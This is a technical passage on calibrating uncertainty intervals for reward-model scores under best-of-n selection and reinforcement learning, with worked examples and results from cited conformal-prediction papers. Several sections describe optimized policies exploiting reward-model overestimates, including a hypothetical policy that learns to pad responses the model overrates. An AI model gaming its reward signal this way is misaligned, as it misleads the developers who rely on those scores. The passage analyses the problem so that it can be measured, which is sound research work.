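The simplest protection is to set aside a random sample of the current policy's responses to ordinary prompts, have people rate them, and keep those ratings out of training and selection. Split conformal prediction then works as usual for new responses from the same policy to the same mix of prompts, even if models chose all the training data. The earlier bound on the miss rate for a single calibration set also applies if each rating comes from a different, independently drawn prompt. When the policy changes, the developer needs a new sample but can add the old one to the training data.

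## Do the intervals hold for outputs that were optimized to score well?

The intervals don't hold for optimized outputs if the developer calibrated them on ordinary responses. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favor responses that the reward model overrates, so its errors on them are larger than on a random sample and are mostly overestimates. Reweighting the calibration data can restore coverage, but after strong optimization, so few calibration responses resemble the optimized ones that many intervals become infinitely wide.

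This happens even if people rated a perfectly random sample and the model is right on average. Suppose each score is the true grade plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. A 90% margin calibrated on random responses is 1.64 points. If the developer draws 64 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, its score is on average 3.3 points above the mean. About half of that difference, 1.7 points, is error, as in the first section's example of selecting on noise. The interval contains the true grade only about half the time, and when it misses, the score is nearly always too high.

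UARM's guarantee doesn't cover outputs optimized to score well, because it assumes exchangeability. Pan and colleagues take their calibration data from the training distribution, and they name severe distribution shift during policy optimization as a limitation.

### Giving more weight to the relevant errors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapt split conformal prediction to a change in the inputs. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times as likely response x is under the new distribution as under the calibration distribution. With m calibration responses, the error on response i gets the weight

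pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(X_m) + w(x)).

As in the earlier weighted methods, the margin is the weighted 1 − α quantile of the errors, with the remaining share of the weight assigned to an infinite error. Here, that share has w(x) in its numerator.

Coverage is at least 1 − α under three conditions. The shift must be a covariate shift, in which the mix of responses changes but people would still rate any given response the same way. The developer must know w, at least up to a constant factor. The calibration distribution must be able to produce every response that the new distribution can. Barber and colleagues note that coverage is correct only if the ratio w is exact or closely approximated.

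Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest, over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the test points. When they resampled the test points to favor certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights raised it to 90.8%. Weights estimated by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs gave 91.0% coverage.

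Coverage varied more from split to split with the weights, because a few calibration points had most of the influence. A common estimate of how many equally weighted points they are worth is the effective sample size,

(Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

Unweighted intervals calibrated on that many points, and tested without the shift, varied by almost the same amount.

### Best-of-n, worked exactly

Best-of-n selection is a covariate shift with a known density ratio. Selection uses only the reward model's scores, so it changes which responses appear but not how people would rate them. Suppose the developer has ratings for one random response to each of m prompts, and let F(s) be the probability that a random response to a given prompt scores at most s. The highest of n scores is at most s only if all n are, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. Taking the derivative and dividing by the density of a single score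 gives the ratio

w = n · F(s)^(n−1).

For n = 64, a calibration response at the 99th percentile of scores for its prompt has a weight of 34, one at the 95th percentile has 2.5, and one at the median has almost zero. The developer can estimate F by drawing and scoring more responses to each prompt, without collecting more human ratings.

F(s) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 for a random response, provided that no two scores tie. The average of w is therefore 1 and the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), so the effective share of the calibration data is

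(2n − 1)/n².

At n = 64 this is 3.1%. For a response whose score is near the top for its prompt, w is close to its maximum of n. The m calibration weights add up to about m, so the infinite error gets n/(m + n) of the total weight. A 90% interval is finite only if this share is at most 10%, which takes about 9n ratings.

| n | Effective number of responses out of 1,000 | Ratings needed for a finite 90% interval at the top score |
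|---|---|---|
| 4 | 438 | 36 |
| 16 | 121 | 144 |
| 64 | 31 | 576 |
| 256 | 8 | 2,304 |

With 500 calibration responses and n = 64, the infinite error gets 64/564, or 11.3%, of the total weight when the response is top-scoring, so the interval is infinite. Not every selected response scores that high, and if the calibration weights add up to exactly 500, about 13% of selected responses get an infinite interval. But the sum of the calibration weights has a standard deviation of about 125, and if it is 375, the share rises to 35%.

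When the intervals are finite, they are also wider. In the example with normal errors, the margin would have to grow from 1.64 to about 2.7 points. Much of that width is wasted because the interval extends equally above and below a score that is usually too high. If the developer calibrates the signed errors instead of their sizes, the interval runs from about 2.9 points below the score to 0.4 below it and is about half as wide. Keeping both ends finite then takes about twice as many ratings.

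Weighting restores average coverage, but the intervals can still miss the worst exploits. Suppose one response in 1,000 is padded in a way that gives it the highest score for its prompt. Best-of-64 selection then picks a padded response for about 6% of prompts. A calibration set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no padded ones. The margin is then based entirely on ordinary responses, and the intervals may miss every padded one. This can happen without violating the guarantee, which averages over calibration sets as well as prompts.

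For new ratings, it is again better to sample the outputs that will be used. The developer can run best-of-64 on each calibration prompt, have people rate only the winner, and use ordinary split conformal prediction. All 500 ratings then count fully, whereas 500 reweighted ratings of random responses would have an effective sample size of about 16. Reweighting is mainly useful for ratings the developer already has, or for comparing several values of n with the same ratings.

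### Why reinforcement learning is worse

Best-of-64 selection can't make any response more than 64 times as likely, but the factor exp(r/β) from KL-penalized reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed under the reference policy, the effective share of calibration data from that policy is

exp(−2 · KL).

Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. For a reinforcement learning policy with the same divergence, 1,000 calibration responses would be worth fewer than two, compared with 31 for best-of-64. At a divergence of 10, about 485 million would be worth one. Real policies don't match this formula exactly, but the ratios also grow quickly in the earlier example of 300 tokens, each 5% more probable.

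Estimating the ratio with a classifier doesn't avoid the problem. In the aircraft noise experiment, a random forest estimated a probability of 1 that a point came from the test set in about 2% of cases, which would have made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues prevented this by capping the estimated probability at 99%. A good classifier could probably recognize a heavily optimized policy's answers nearly every time. Capping its probabilities in the same way would keep the intervals finite, but the weights would no longer be correct, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

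An infinite interval is at least a correct warning that the data contain almost no information about the response, but it doesn't help the developer choose among 64 responses if they all have infinite intervals.

### When the training ratings shape the policy

The weights so far assume that the calibration ratings did not influence the reward model. But full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ reuse the training ratings for calibration, and those ratings affect which responses the policy writes. If a judge gives one bulleted answer a surprisingly high rating, the reward model scores other bulleted answers higher and the policy writes more of them.

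Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The ratings for a given response stay the same, but the distribution of new responses depends on the training data. They correct for it with full conformal prediction, which tests each possible rating y for the new response. The weight of training response i is

w(Xᵢ) = p(Xᵢ | all the other training data and the new response with rating y) / p₀(Xᵢ).

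The numerator is the probability that the policy would have produced response i if the developer had trained on the new response and everything else except i. The denominator is the probability that the original data source would have produced response i. With these weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any model that doesn't depend on the order of its training data.

In principle, the developer has to retrain the model for every training response and every candidate rating. With ridge regression, the predictions are linear in the candidate rating y, so n + 1 models are enough. For a language model, the developer would have to repeat the policy's training too. Splitting the data again avoids the retraining and makes the simpler weights correct.

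#### Designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on protein design, which closely resembles policy optimization. In their first experiment, they chose proteins with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted brightness). This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of 1/β. Other scientists had already measured all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, so the team could check any design against its measurement.

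They trained ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random variants and repeated each experiment 2,000 times. For blue fluorescence, coverage of the 90% intervals was slightly above 90%, reaching at most 92.4%. But the intervals widened as λ grew. With 96 training variants and λ = 4, or with 96 or 192 and λ = 6, many contained the entire range of brightness in the data.

Interval widths can help a developer decide when to stop optimizing. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 a design's whole interval became less likely to lie above the brightness of an existing parent protein. For blue fluorescence, that probability kept rising up to λ = 6. A developer could choose β similarly, by checking whether the lower ends of the intervals still rise with the scores.

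The second experiment used a neural network trained on more than seven million variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy, with 10,000 others for calibration. Coverage stayed very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7.

These results show that the correction works when the developer knows the relevant probabilities and the original data cover the whole space of possible outputs. In the fluorescence experiment, every variant was equally likely to appear in the training data, but no set of rated answers covers the possible answers to a prompt in that way.

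*Is novelty predictable?*, a 2023 paper on designing proteins, makes the related point that the interval for a protein depends on the design algorithm as well as on the model and the data. The same is true of text. With 500 calibration responses, an answer at the top of its prompt's score range gets a finite interval if the developer drew it at random, but an infinite one if the developer chose it as the best of 64. The text and the score are the same in both cases, but answers chosen for their high scores are more likely to be overrated.

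### A weighted jackknife+

*JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) applies density-ratio weights to the jackknife+. Its interval is the weighted jackknife+ interval from the previous section, with these weights in place of fixed ones.

In the example with nine ratings, the model overrated response 6 by two points when it was left out. Suppose the new distribution gives response 6 a weight of 3, while the other eight responses and the new response each have a weight of 1. The eight smallest values of "prediction + R" then have 8/12 of the total weight, which is less than 80%, so the upper end of the 80% interval moves to the ninth value, 8.9. The lower end stays at 4.4, and the interval grows from [4.4, 7.7] to [4.4, 8.9].

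Coverage is at least 1 − 2α, the same guarantee as for the ordinary jackknife+. The proof again compares the data points in pairs, but it limits the total weight of the strange points to 2α rather than their number. Unlike the fixed weights for gradual change, density-ratio weights lose no further coverage if the shift is a covariate shift and the weights are correct.

The guarantee requires the new distribution to be independent of the training data. This rules out the most natural use, in which a developer trains a reward model on all the ratings and puts intervals around the responses that model selected. The guarantee can still hold if the developer uses one reward model to guide the policy and builds the intervals for a second model trained on separate ratings of the original policy's responses.

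#### Tests of coverage and width

Prinster, Liu and Saria tested the weighted jackknife+ on five public data sets, on aircraft noise, wine quality, wave energy, superconductors and crime. They trained neural networks and random forests on 200 points at a time, then resampled the test points so that the effective sample size was about 50. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method's average coverage was above its 90% target on every data set with both kinds of model. Its median interval was generally narrower than the jackknife-minmax interval and about as wide as that of weighted split conformal prediction.

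Its coverage also varied less across repetitions than that of weighted split conformal prediction, which trained on only half of the points. With neural networks on the wave energy data, the standard deviation of coverage was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the split method. On the crime data, both were about 4.4 points.

The ordinary jackknife+ lost coverage in many of these tests but not on the wave energy data, even under stronger shifts. The team suggests that a shift reduces coverage only if it makes hard-to-predict points more common. Choosing responses by their scores is likely to have this effect because it favors overrated responses.

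The team also approximated the leave-one-out models with influence functions to avoid retraining. For a network with 25 hidden units, this cut the computing time on the aircraft noise data from 59 minutes to between 1 and 11 seconds. On three of the five data sets, the approach was the only approximate method that consistently reached or nearly reached 90% coverage. However, the team had chosen the regularization strength by checking the coverage of approximate jackknife+ intervals in preliminary tests. The approximation's guarantee also requires the loss to curve upward around its minimum, a condition that large neural networks often don't meet.

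### Adjusting the intervals during training

Another option is to keep collecting ratings while the policy changes and to correct the intervals as they miss. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method of this kind, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working rate αₜ, which sets the margin at step t. After people rate the response, the developer updates the rate by

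αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the rating fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.001. The rate therefore stays level when there are nine hits for every miss.

This rule controls the long-run share of misses for any sequence of responses. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the interval is infinite and can't miss. If it reaches 1, the interval is empty and always misses. The rate therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Its total change over T steps is η times the difference between αT and the number of misses, so if it starts at 0.1,

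|share of misses − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + η)/(ηT).

With η = 0.01, the share of misses is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 ratings and within 0.9 points after 10,000. After 70 ratings, the limit on this gap is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. A larger η tightens the limit but makes the interval width fluctuate more.

The proof requires a fresh rating after every interval, but not exchangeability, a density ratio or a stable policy. Reinforcement learning can produce thousands of responses in the time it takes a person to rate one. The developer could rate a small random sample from each batch, but the intervals would then adapt more slowly than the policy changes.

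Pan and colleagues compared weighted conformal prediction and adaptive conformal inference with other reward-model methods. On UltraFeedback, R² for the least uncertain half of the responses was 0.646 with weighting and 0.678 with the adaptive method, better than split conformal prediction but well below UARM. But they used ordinary test sets, not responses from a policy optimized against the reward model, and they left adaptive calibration during policy training to future work.

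#### Coverage over time

The long-run guarantee doesn't apply to any single response. Suppose a policy starts padding its responses in a way that the reward model overrates by six points. With η = 0.01 and a working rate of 0.1, the intervals could miss 12 rated responses in a row before they become infinite. By then, the policy may already have learned from many padded responses. The misses also widen the intervals for concise answers, because the update depends only on hits and misses, not on the kind of response.

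Srinivas (2025) notes in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that covering each new value with 90% probability is practically impossible if the data can be completely arbitrary. As with conditional coverage, a method would have to include about 90% of the whole scale on average. Requiring 90% coverage only on average over time avoids this, but doesn't ensure that the intervals are narrow. Srinivas proves that the earlier adaptive methods can't keep their average width within a small multiple of the width of the best fixed interval.

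Srinivas gives an algorithm that limits the width on any sequence but misses more often. If it is allowed intervals up to μ times as wide as the best fixed interval, the number of misses can exceed the target by a factor that grows with log(1/s)/log μ, where s is the smallest width of interest as a fraction of the scale. For s = 0.01, log(1/s)/log μ is 2.9 when μ is 5 and 1.5 when μ is 20. No algorithm can do much better on arbitrary data. But if the data are exchangeable, an algorithm can come close to the target coverage with intervals no wider than the best fixed interval or s, whichever is larger.
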